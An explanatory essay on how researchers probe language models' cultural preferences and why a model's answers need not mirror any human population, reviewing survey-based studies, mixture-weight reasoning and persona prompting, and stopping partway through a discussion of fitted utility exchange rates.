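# Why a language model's cultural preferences need not match any human population or period

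## What a cultural probe measures and what mirroring a population would require

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that developers train on text to predict what text comes next. Its answers to questions about religion, family, work and politics follow patterns. For example, a model may regularly favour the secular option over the religious one, or one nationality over another. An encoded cultural preference is a regular tendency to favour some values, tastes or groups over others. Researchers look for such preferences with a probe, a set of artificial inputs that they vary systematically to infer what the model favours.

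Saying that a model encodes a cultural preference means only that its answers lean one way with some regularity, which doesn't require the model to be an agent. An attitude, by contrast, is an agent's evaluation of some object under the definition that Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) adopt in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, a survey of the field. They count the model as the agent.

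Whether that lean represents the opinions of a particular population or period, such as Americans, English speakers or the 2020s, depends on where the answers come from and what would count as a match.

### From a corpus to an answer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as a probability distribution over next tokens (words or pieces of words) given a context (all the text so far). Asking many people to continue the same text also produces a distribution. *Learning to vary* (2025), a study of how much such continuations differ, lists 35 human continuations of the words "There are now rumblings that". Six are "are", four are "can", "sound" and "shake" appear three times each, and eleven words appear once each. A model that matched these people's distribution exactly would give "are" a probability of 6/35, or about 17%.

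A language model first trains on a body of text called its corpus. At each point in the corpus, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this penalty slightly. Suppose one question occurs many times in the corpus, followed by "yes" in 65% of cases and "no" in 35%. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average penalty is −0.65 log q − 0.35 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.65. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequency in the text, not towards the wiser answer or towards giving the more common answer every time.

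Real models reproduce the frequencies in their training data only roughly. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the models assigned the right solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, and the split was closer to even when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. When the errors were random, the largest model in that comparison assigned the right solution 59.0%. Models of every size also slightly favored the right solution over one consistent false rule of a different construction, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. These results concern mathematics rather than attitudes, but an opinion that a whole community shares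 looks more like a consistent rule than a random error, and for most of the consistent rules the models nearly reproduced the frequencies in the corpus.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to be helpful. Given a survey question, it may answer, or it may write more survey questions, because in a questionnaire one question often follows another. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and then rewarding outputs that people or automated checks rate well. The training cutoff is the date after which no text was included in training, but much of the corpus may be far older.

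### An invented probe

The following question and the numbers after it are made up: "A housing association has one flat to let and two applicants. Both are nurses aged 34 with the same income and good references. Applicant 1 is a Methodist and Applicant 2 is a Buddhist. Which applicant should get the flat? Answer 1 or 2."

The applicants differ only in their religion and their place in the list. The researcher records the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens "1" and "2". If these are 0.63 and 0.27, the remaining 0.10 is spread over other openings such as "Both" or "I". Dividing 0.63 by 0.90, the total for the two permitted answers, gives the Methodist a share of 0.70.

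Models can favour an option because of its place in the list, so the researcher swaps the applicants. As Applicant 2, the Methodist gets 0.50. The average over the two orders is 0.60, so the preference for the Methodist is 10 points above an even split. Being listed first adds another 10 points, which is unrelated to religion. The researcher repeats this with other jobs, wordings and pairs of religions, and reports the average and how much it varies. To study age or nationality, the researcher varies that feature and keeps religion fixed.

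Ma and colleagues describe two ways of getting the model's answer. One compares the probabilities of the option labels, as here. The other lets the model write freely and then sorts the response into categories.

A researcher who translates the question into Arabic and also mentions that the user is Egyptian has changed two things at once. Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, separated their effects by running prompts in English and in the local language, each with and without a country label. With the country label held constant, the local language moved Claude's answers towards collectivist values and Gemini's towards individualist ones. A researcher who changed the label and the language together would have attributed the whole shift to the country.

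### The model's answer and its answer for someone else

In the housing question, the applicants' religions are given and the model is asked for its own choice between them. This is an own-answer probe, since the model is not told to answer for any population. A described-population probe specifies the respondents' religion instead, for example by asking how Methodists in Ohio would allocate the flat. A good result on that probe shows knowledge about Methodists in Ohio, which the model can have without sharing their preferences. Similarly, a Norwegian sociologist may know the Egyptian survey figures by heart and agree with few of the majority views in them.

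Models show the same gap. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) to four models. Researchers repeat the WVS in many countries in successive waves, and it often serves as the human baseline. The study covered 13 language-country combinations and four ways of asking: with no country in the prompt, with the user saying where they are from, with an instruction to answer as if from that country, and with a request to predict how someone from there would answer. It then measured how far each answer was from the recorded answers of that country's respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

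GPT-5.4's own answers, given in English with no country named, were on average about 0.34 away from a country's answers. Telling it the user's country barely reduced the distance (0.336). Asking it to answer as if from the country reduced it to 0.313, and asking it to predict the country's answers reduced it to 0.270. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it worked no better than role-play. So at least three of the four models could match a country's answers more closely than they did by default, and the answers they gave depended on the researcher's wording.

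Some of the remaining distance comes from the measurement itself. The 21,008 responses in the study amount to one answer for each combination of question, country, model and way of asking. If 62% of a country chooses one of two unordered options, a single answer naming the majority option is still 0.38 away from the country's distribution, because it doesn't represent the other 38%.

A prompt that tells the model to answer as a described person also names a population, so it is a described-population probe. A silicon sample is a collection of many such answers, each given under a different persona, that a researcher uses in place of human respondents. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, used matched personas to study how a model answers when the prompt describes nobody. They tested JEV, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a probability for every answer option and never writes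 text. They gave it the 24 items of the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire that scores national cultures on six dimensions such as individualism. JEV answered as 12 Saudi personas, as 12 American personas with the same ages and genders, and with no persona. For each item, they calculated an expected answer by multiplying the number of each of the five options by its probability and adding the results.

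In English, the average Saudi and American personas were 100.3 index points apart. The default answers, given with no persona, were 111.0 points from the Saudi average and 61.5 from the American one. Measured only along the line between the two averages, the default was 8% of the way from American to Saudi, so it would have looked American. But nearly all of its distance from the American average was off that line, in directions that the contrast between the two countries does not capture. Knowing that the default was closer to American than to Saudi is therefore little help in locating it. Both averages also came from JEV's own renderings of Americans and Saudis, not from human respondents.

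### What mirroring would take

Anyone who claims that a model mirrors a population has to specify which people, and when. "Western culture" is not specific enough, and neither is "Egyptians" without a year. Wedgwood and colleagues define their target as the respondents whom the WVS interviewed in a given language in a given country during its 2017–2022 wave, using the survey's own weighting and excluding those who gave no substantive answer.

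The national scores used as a reference can also be flawed. The published scores that Asseri and Asseri used came from different respondents, periods and versions of the questionnaire. Each index contains a constant that the researcher is free to choose, and nobody has reported the constants behind the published scores. The distance between a model and a country on that scale is therefore undetermined. Asseri and Asseri compared only differences between profiles, where the constant cancels out.

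Once the population and date are fixed, the simplest requirement is that the model's answers have the same distribution as the population's. If 62% of the population chooses an option, the model should choose it with probability 0.62, and the same applies to every option of every question. When the options have no order, researchers usually measure the mismatch by the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the distributions equal. When the options are ordered, they also count how far each answer would have to move.

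Many comparisons look only at averages, so the spread of answers needs a separate check. If half of a country's people answer 1 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the other half answer 10, the average is 5.5, the same as for a model that alternates between 5 and 6. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared people's preferences with model responses in five languages, drawing 20 responses per prompt. People within each country differed widely, but the models' responses clustered around secular values and self-expression in every language except Hindi, where some models switched to more traditional values.

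A researcher can also accidentally lose the spread in a model's answers. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.65 and the researcher records only its likeliest answer, every recorded answer will be yes. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that about 100 sampled runs were needed to compare averages stably, and several hundred to compare distributions. Most earlier studies had drawn between one and ten.

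To mirror a population, a model must also reproduce the correlations between people's answers, a requirement that researchers skip most often. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match a country on each question separately and still combine the answers in ways that hardly anyone there does. To test for this, Libovický ran the whole questionnaire in each of many conversations and treated each conversation as one respondent. He computed the correlation between every pair of questions, first across conversations and then across human respondents, and measured how far apart the two sets of correlations were.

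The setup that came closest to American averages was a Mistral model that gave reasons before answering. Its mean squared difference from the US survey was 0.022, within the range of 0.009 to 0.024 that separates Western countries from one another. However, its answers correlated too strongly with one another. Its correlations lay 1.62 from the American ones, while no two human populations in the comparison were more than 0.95 apart. These were small models, and a sceptic could reject the assumption that a conversation can be treated as a person. But without that assumption, it is hard to see what mirroring a population could mean at this level, and matching averages cannot settle whether a model does it.

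### The mixture formula

If a model reproduces frequencies, and many kinds of people wrote the corpus, then its answer to a question that gives no hint of who is answering should be roughly a weighted average:

share answering yes ≈ w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + w₃·a₃ + …

Each term stands for one source of text, defined as one kind of writing by one group in one period, such as forum posts by Moroccan students in the 2010s or British newspaper articles from the 1950s. The a is the share of yes answers in that source's text, and the w is the source's share of all the text. The w's are called mixture weights and add up to 1. *SoK* (2023), a review of what language models memorise, likewise describes training data as a mixture over sources. The weights are based on amounts of text, whereas a survey counts people.

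Two groups are enough to show the consequence, if one leaves periods and kinds of writing aside.

| | Share of people | Share of text | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25% | 75% | 80% |
| Group B | 75% | 25% | 20% |

Weighting the two groups by their share of the population gives 35% support (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20). Weighting them by their share of the text gives 65% (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20). A model that learned the text perfectly would show a clear majority in favour, although a clear majority of the population is against. Its 65% would also match neither group, since support is 80% in group A, which writes the most, and 20% in the other.

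The example also shows why the requirements for mirroring have to be checked separately. A split of 65 to 35 has the same spread as a split of 35 to 65. Suppose a second question divides the groups in the same way, and the answers to the two questions are unrelated within each group. The correlation between the questions is then about 0.30 both among the people and in the text. The text matches the population on spread and correlation but differs from it by 30 points in the level of support.

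On a single question, 65% can be read as the opinion of an imaginary society with three members of group A for every member of group B, a ratio set by how many words each group contributes. But that ratio changes with the topic. If group B writes most of the text about farming and group A writes most of the text about software, the society's makeup will differ between questions on those topics. A third country where 65% happen to be in favour would also match the model on this question, even if it contributed nothing to the corpus.

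A model's average answer may not be proportional to the text it was trained on. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They then built eleven training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. When the models answered directly, the larger group's lead was bigger in their answers than in the training examples. When they reasoned first, their answers followed the shares almost in proportion. On questions outside the training examples, the models still favoured the larger group, but this preference stopped growing once the group's share passed about 70%. The experiment used post-training on survey answers, so the results apply to a pretraining corpus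 only by analogy. If the analogy holds for direct answers, the model in the example would land above 65%, closer to group A.

The assumption of "no hint of who is answering" is a larger simplification, because a model learns answers conditional on context, and the context usually contains clues about the writer. Andreas demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third would assert anything from either. He trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles, without labels showing who wrote which. The articles that the network generated contradicted one another, but 31% were individually consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and the remaining 36% only with the third. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's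 internal state with 98% accuracy. Andreas notes that real models do this less cleanly, but they too blend views across many answers to a question asked without context, and much less within a text that already shows what kind of author wrote it.

In the formula, context changes the weights. If the question to the model contains a phrase that is nine times as common in group B's writing as in group A's, the odds that a member of A wrote the text fall from 3:1 to 3:9. Group A's weight drops from 75% to 25%, and the predicted support drops from 65% to 35%. This happens to be the population's true figure, so a researcher who tried only that wording would report that the model mirrors the population.

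Even a bare survey question gives some evidence about its writer, since its language, spelling and multiple-choice layout resemble some people's text more than other people's. There is a further reason to doubt that an assistant's answers reflect the raw blend. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, an own-answer probe of a chatbot always has a specified writer, even when the researcher specifies none, and the formula describes the base model from which that character came.

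## The views that a model mirrors people: a whole culture or one over-represented group

Some researchers argue that a model mirrors a whole culture, because written language records the culture and a program that learns the language well enough learns the culture too. Others argue that a model mirrors the opinions of one group, because that group wrote far more of the record than others did. The measurements behind both views are mostly sound, but they support a weaker claim than that a model mirrors people.

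### Text as the record of a culture

A child can learn that people expect nurses to be women without being taught it, by meeting the association often enough and generalising from it. In *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*, the sociologists Nelson and Einhorn connect this account of learning with the distributional hypothesis that words get their meaning from the contexts in which they appear. If both ideas are right, a program that tracks which words occur together learns from some of the same evidence as the child.

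Researchers first tested this idea on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. In word2vec, an influential set of embeddings from Google, the words closest to "she" included "homemaker", "nurse" and "librarian", and those closest to "he" included "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher". Computer scientists treated these associations as a defect and tried to remove them, but sociologists saw a way to measure culture, because the writers of the text seemed to really hold those associations.

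*Echoes of Culture* (Charlesworth and Cunningham, 2024) compared such numbers with the attitudes of living English speakers, measured in two ways. An explicit measure asks people directly what they think of a topic. An implicit measure infers their attitude, usually from how quickly they pair the topic with pleasant and unpleasant words. Embeddings built from current English text correlated strongly with the implicit measures and not with the explicit ones. The correlation with implicit attitudes persisted when the embeddings came from 200 years of English books, and in most of 53 other languages.

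This result strongly supports the first view, but it creates two difficulties for reading a chatbot's survey answers as a culture's opinion. First, the World Values Survey and similar polls ask people directly, so they collect explicit attitudes, which the text did not track. Second, the correlation persists across texts from other periods and languages, though the participants are alive now and speak English. If old books and texts in Turkish or Korean would give much the same correlation with their attitudes, then a strong correlation cannot show that the text came from these people or from this century. An association that most societies share, such as preferring health to illness, would produce this pattern.

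Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, linked particular texts to particular people. They took BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, and trained it further on one week of coronavirus coverage from a single outlet (CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio). Then they turned poll questions into sentences with a gap. One sentence stated that closing most businesses was [blank] to address the outbreak. Before the news training, BERT gave "necessary" a probability of 0.188. For each possible answer, Chu and colleagues added up the probabilities of the word and its synonyms in the news-trained model and divided by the same total in the original BERT. This ratio measures how far a week of one outlet's coverage had shifted the model towards that answer.

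Chu and colleagues compared the scores with the answers of people who had named the outlet as their main source of news, in four national surveys from March to June 2020. Each survey took place the week after the coverage. The correlation between the scores and the shares of people choosing each answer was 0.458 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.553), compared with 0.274 (0.151 to 0.388) for BERT without news training. The news-trained score still helped to predict the answers after they controlled for each audience's age, education, race and gender, and the predictions were better for audiences that followed the news closely.

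A correlation of 0.458 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the answers, and the two intervals overlap a little. It shows that the scores rise and fall with public support, but not that they match its level. Still, this is good evidence that text carries information about the opinions of the people who read it. The text would reflect those opinions whether the coverage changed people's minds or people chose outlets they already agreed with.

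Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, extended the idea to general models. They gave a model demographic information about a person and compared the resulting votes and word associations with those of real people. They called a good match algorithmic fidelity, which Nelson and Einhorn explain as a correspondence between relationships in the model and those in the social world. Silicon samples rest on the view that a model contains the outlooks of many groups and that the right description brings out the right one. This also gives the first view an answer to the problem of unequal weights, because a researcher who names a group gives it more weight.

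Nelson and Einhorn are less confident about general models. They point out that researchers who used the older word embeddings had often chosen the corpus themselves, so they knew whose perspective they were measuring. Nelson had earlier trained embeddings on nineteenth-century narratives from the American South. In these embeddings, both Black and White women appeared closer to domestic life than men did, but Black women appeared closer to the economy and White women closer to high culture. These associations belong to a specific place and time, at least as far as the surviving narratives record them. Chu and colleagues had the same advantage because they knew the outlet, the week and the audience.

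A general model has learned from many languages, communities and centuries, and Nelson and Einhorn ask whether a model that has encoded everyone's culture can "still represent anyone's". A defender of algorithmic fidelity could reply that the separate perspectives survive inside the model and only need recovering. Nelson and Einhorn tried a simple version of this with Google's Gemma model by amplifying an internal pattern of activity associated with cats. At a moderate strength the model wrote coherently from a cat's point of view, but at a higher strength its output became incoherent. They doubt that the method extends easily to a nineteenth-century abolitionist, for example, whose outlook is a system of beliefs and experiences rather than a single concept. So the evidence for the first view is strongest for models trained on a narrow, known corpus, unlike a commercial chatbot's.

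### One group's opinions

The second view is that a model mirrors the group over-represented among the writers of its training text, usually identified as people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) argue that people elsewhere are less likely to be literate, to be online or to have their writing where AI companies can easily collect it. They cite a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people, almost half of the world, had no internet access as of 2023. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) makes the same case. Atari and colleagues add that the people who rate a model's outputs also apply their own society's idea of what counts as offensive. Their title refers to their complaint that AI researchers call a model's responses "human" without specifying which humans they mean.

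The best-known studies supporting these views tested models released between 2020 and 2024. Developers have since replaced those models, so the numbers are out of date, but later researchers have adopted the methods and many of the conclusions.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues collected 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls of American adults, on subjects from guns to automation. They split the respondents into 60 groups by traits such as age, income, religion and ideology. They then asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the same questions and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter, leaving out refusals.

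The score comparing a model with a group is 1 minus the distance the model's answers would have to move along the ordered options to match the group's, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, averaged over all questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match. In an invented example, a group splits 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% over four options, and a model always picks the first. 30% of the group's answers are one step away from the model's, 15% are two steps away and 5% are three. The average distance is 0.75 steps out of a possible 3, or 0.25, so the score is 0.75. A model that gave each option 25% would also score 0.75. A score in the 0.70s can therefore come from a model that always picks the group's favourite answer or from one that has no preference.

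The four base models resembled one another and were nearest to moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the models were alike because they had learned from similar snapshots of the internet. After post-training, OpenAI's models moved towards liberal, well-educated, wealthier and less religious Americans, though the shift in ideology and income scores is clear only for the two most recent models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. AI21's post-trained model stayed close to the base models. OpenAI had described the people who rated its outputs as mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. These demographics fit the shift, but Santurkar and colleagues don't claim to have traced it to the raters, because the data behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public.

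Santurkar and colleagues also checked whether each model stayed nearest to the same group across topics. For a typical trait, the group nearest to text-davinci-003 on a topic was also its nearest group overall in 57.5% of topics. For text-davinci-002, the figure was 50.2%. On religion, both models were nearest to conservatives. One would expect this variation if the mixture weights depend on the topic, but it is hard to explain if a single over-represented group supplies all the opinions.

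The same study tested the claim behind silicon samples. Santurkar and colleagues asked each model 500 contentious questions, describing one of 22 groups to it each time. They described each group in three ways and, for every question, kept whichever description worked best. Even with this generous scoring, most models became only modestly better at matching the groups. The improvement was similar across groups, so a group that a model had matched badly at the start usually remained behind the others.

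In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey to an Anthropic model. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. This looks like good support for the view that a model mirrors one over-represented group, because the corpus was mostly English and most of the raters were North American. However, the researchers were surprised to find that varying the amount of training on human ratings had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Post-training seems to have moved OpenAI's models towards particular groups without doing the same to Anthropic's.

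They then translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The answers didn't move towards those of Russia, China and Turkey, as they should have if a language brings its speakers' culture with it. Asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than like Russians. One question was whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protest, or whether the government should be able to stop them. In Turkish, the model chose free speech, while 57% of respondents in Turkey had chosen government control. Asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, it chose government control. The model had some knowledge of Turkish opinion, but didn't use it when simply asked in Turkish. Venkata found in 2026 that newer models' answers do change with the language, although Claude's and Gemini's moved in opposite directions.

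Atari and colleagues used the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey, which covers 94,278 people in 65 nations. They drew 1,000 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT and kept 262 variables. A cluster analysis placed GPT closest to the United States and Uruguay, then to countries such as Canada, Britain and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were the farthest away. They also measured GPT's similarity to each nation by correlating its answers with that nation's average answers. Across the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, similarity fell as that distance grew (r = −0.70). Similarity rose with national wealth (r = 0.85).

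GPT also resembled people in WEIRD societies on a test of reasoning habits. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in these societies tend to pair hair with beard, because both belong to one category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because one is used on the other. GPT's pairings were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This matters for the view that models mirror one over-represented group because it extends the resemblance beyond opinions, which post-training might have targeted, to a task with no obvious political content.

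*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) covers more countries than any other comparison. Tao and colleagues later extended it to models released up to May 2024. They used a map that political scientists draw from ten survey questions. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all fell towards the self-expression end, nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and farthest from African and Islamic ones. Tao and colleagues list the English prompts, the training corpus and the values of an American development team as possible causes, but their data cannot separate these.

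Their prompt told the model that it was "an average human being" or, in other versions, a typical person or a world citizen. This describes a population, though very vaguely, so the prompt is closer to a described-population probe than to an own-answer probe. The average human being does not live in northern Europe, so if the model was following the instruction, the experiment measured a mistaken picture of humanity rather than the model's own values. Atari and colleagues found a similar picture when they asked GPT how an average person would describe themselves. As they had predicted, GPT listed personal traits of the kind that WEIRD people list. Neither Santurkar and colleagues nor Durmus and colleagues included such a description in their default questions, so this doubt does not apply to their results.

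### Tests from 2025 and 2026

There is less evidence on newer models than the literature's confident tone suggests. In *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), Qi, Papyshev and colleagues repeated the comparison with 47 questions and 64 countries and territories, but they deliberately chose an old model, GPT-3.5 Instruct. They did so because GPT-4 and similar models refused to answer more often and tended to put extreme probabilities on one option, which made them hard to compare with a spread of human answers.

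The study scored every country separately on the five WEIRD traits of being Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. A higher score on any one trait went with a closer match to the model's answers. When all five were analysed together, only being Western and being rich still made a difference, and being rich made the larger one. The model matched East Asian countries and Russia relatively well. "Western" therefore partly stands in for "wealthy", and a researcher who picks Japan as the non-Western comparison will underestimate how badly the model fits poorer countries.

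Qi and colleagues also tested the usual explanation, that the model resembles whoever wrote the most text. They had no access to the corpus, so they used internet statistics instead. The number of internet users in a country did not correlate with how well the model matched that country. A rating of internet freedom explained part of why the model matched Western and rich countries better, but left much of the difference unexplained. The number of users is a crude substitute for the amount of text, since a country can have hundreds of millions of users who write in a language or on platforms that the corpus barely includes. Still, the usual explanation has less direct support than one would expect from how often it is repeated.

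For current models, the best evidence comes from studies with other aims. The responses collected in 2025 for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* clustered around secular and self-expression values in four of its five languages, on the same side of the map as Tao and colleagues had found GPT-4o. In 2026, Asseri and Asseri found that JEV's answers without a persona were closer to its American personas than to its Saudi ones. Both results suggest that the lean persists. However, neither study repeated the earlier rankings, which covered between 64 and 107 countries, and Asseri and Asseri compared only two nationalities.

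Some of the apparent continuity between studies comes from how later papers cite earlier ones. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Tao and colleagues found every model squarely among the secular, self-expressive countries, whatever culture the prompt specified. But Tao and colleagues describe GPT-3 and GPT-4 as close to the global average on the secular axis, and GPT-4-turbo as more traditional. The models leaned consistently only toward self-expression, and naming a country in the prompt partly corrected this, bringing the answers of the three newest models closer to that country in 71% to 81% of cases.

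### The nearest group can be far away

The studies supporting these views rank populations by their distance from the model and emphasize the closest. But some population will always be closest, even if all of them are far away or the answers are chosen at random. To conclude that a model mirrors liberals or Americans, one needs to know how far it is from them and compare that distance with a baseline.

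The table shows how closely three OpenAI models match Americans of each ideology, using scores published by Santurkar and colleagues. The smallest model, ada, is a base model, and the other two had been through post-training.

| Group | ada | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
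| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

Text-davinci-003 is closer to liberals than to any other group, and ada is closest to moderates. Yet ada matches liberals better than text-davinci-003 does (0.798 against 0.721), and it also matches every other group in the table better. Five other models match liberals better too. Calling text-davinci-003 liberal correctly identifies its nearest group, but almost any other model in the study would have been a closer match to American liberals.

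The differences between groups are also small. On a question with four ordered options, a score of 0.721 means the average answer would have to move about 0.84 of a step to match liberals. It would have to move about 1.02 steps to match the very conservative, the worst-matched group. Most of the distance is common to all five groups, and ideology accounts for only 0.18 of a step. The label "high income" is based on an even smaller difference, since text-davinci-003 scored 0.708 with the richest Americans and 0.692 with the poorest.

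Much of the mismatch comes from how widely answers are spread. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while real liberals disagree with one another. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced each group's answers with its most common answer, text-davinci-003 fitted liberals and moderates much better. It approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a level of agreement that no large group of Democrats reaches. Someone who thinks models mirror one over-represented group could fairly reply that they only meant which side the model takes. In that case, the data support saying that the model leans the way liberals lean, but not that it mirrors them. The high scores of ada, a very small model, also need careful interpretation, because answers spread widely over the options can score well with every group.

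Differences between human groups help show how close a model is to a population. Santurkar and colleagues compared their 60 groups and nine models with the American population as a whole, and every group was closer to it than any model was. On most topics, the distance between a model and the population was about as large as that between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

The international studies also show that a model can resemble one country more than most others and still differ widely from it. The United States was among the countries that Durmus and colleagues' model resembled most. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans chose it. Asked about sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" 0.8%, against about 31% of Americans, and gave "depends on the situation"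 67.3%. Durmus and colleagues picked the first question to illustrate overconfidence and the second to show that naming a country steers the model imperfectly, so the typical difference between the model and Americans may well be smaller.

On Tao and colleagues' map, the country nearest to GPT-4 was Australia, at a distance of 0.86, and the country nearest to GPT-4o was Finland, at 0.20. Both models are described as resembling English-speaking and Protestant European countries, although GPT-4's distance is more than four times GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was also 0.21 from Andorra, whose fewer than 100,000 inhabitants cannot have written much of any corpus. The map reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so different sets of answers can land on the same point.

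Tao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer as an average person born and living in Finland, and the distance between its answers and Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. That is about the average distance between GPT-4o's default answers and those of all 107 countries and territories (2.42). The equivalent instruction for Jordan reduced the distance from 4.10 to 0.36. If the default answers had been near Finland's because the model had learned Finnish opinion, naming Finland should have left them roughly where they were. It seems more likely that the default answers happened to fall near Finland's and that the model represented Finnish opinion poorly.

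Atari and colleagues found that GPT's nearest neighbours were WEIRD nations, but that GPT was also an outlier among human populations. They reduced the survey to the combinations of answers that vary most between nations. On the first two combinations, which cover 34.3% of the variation, GPT was near the WEIRD countries. On the third and fourth it was an outlier, which a plot of the first two would not show. Their correlation of −0.70 means that GPT's answers become less like a nation's as the nation becomes less like the United States. This is compatible with GPT being an outlier, because each national similarity behind that figure is itself a correlation. Adding the same amount to every one of GPT's answers would leave all of these similarities unchanged while moving GPT's answers away from every nation's, including America's.

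## The view that a model's preferences match no population

If a model's answers differ greatly from those of even the most similar human population, they may form a pattern that no group of people shares. The model could still have learned that pattern entirely from people. In the earlier invented example, the 65% support matched neither of the two groups that wrote the text.

Blending can't explain every mismatch, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest shares that go into it. If the model in the example had shown 95% support, averaging could not have explained it, since even the more favourable group was only at 80%. Matching no group is therefore weak evidence that a model has preferences of its own. The evidence is much stronger if the model's answer falls outside the groups' range.

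A model can fail to match any population because its average answer differs from every group's. Even when the average is ordinary, the model's answers may vary too little, or may not correlate with each other as people's answers do.

### From paired choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues make the most elaborate case that a model has its own pattern of preferences. They tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. Each prompt asked the model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times. They also averaged the answers over both orders of the options to estimate how likely the model was to prefer one outcome to the other. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs,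 they used an algorithm to select the pairs that looked most informative.

Next they fitted a scale. Each outcome x gets an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y should then be

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. Equal utilities give 0.5. If x is 1 unit above y and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 0.84. The fitting procedure looks for the utilities and variances that come closest to the observed choices.

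The fitted scales also predicted choices that weren't used to fit them, more accurately for larger models. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. The choices therefore have an order, but people's preferences do too, so having an order doesn't by itself show that a model's preferences differ from people's.

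The unusual results come from the exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues described outcomes as a number of lives from some country, varied the number N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Two such curves give the numbers of lives at which the model would be indifferent between the countries. Suppose a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for country B. One life in B is then worth e^2.3, or about 10, lives in A. If a were 0.5 for both, the same gap of 2.3 would make one life in B worth about 100 in A. Because the curves are logarithmic, moderate gaps on the fitted scale become large ratios of lives, so a rate of ten to one doesn't mean the preference is ten times as strong.

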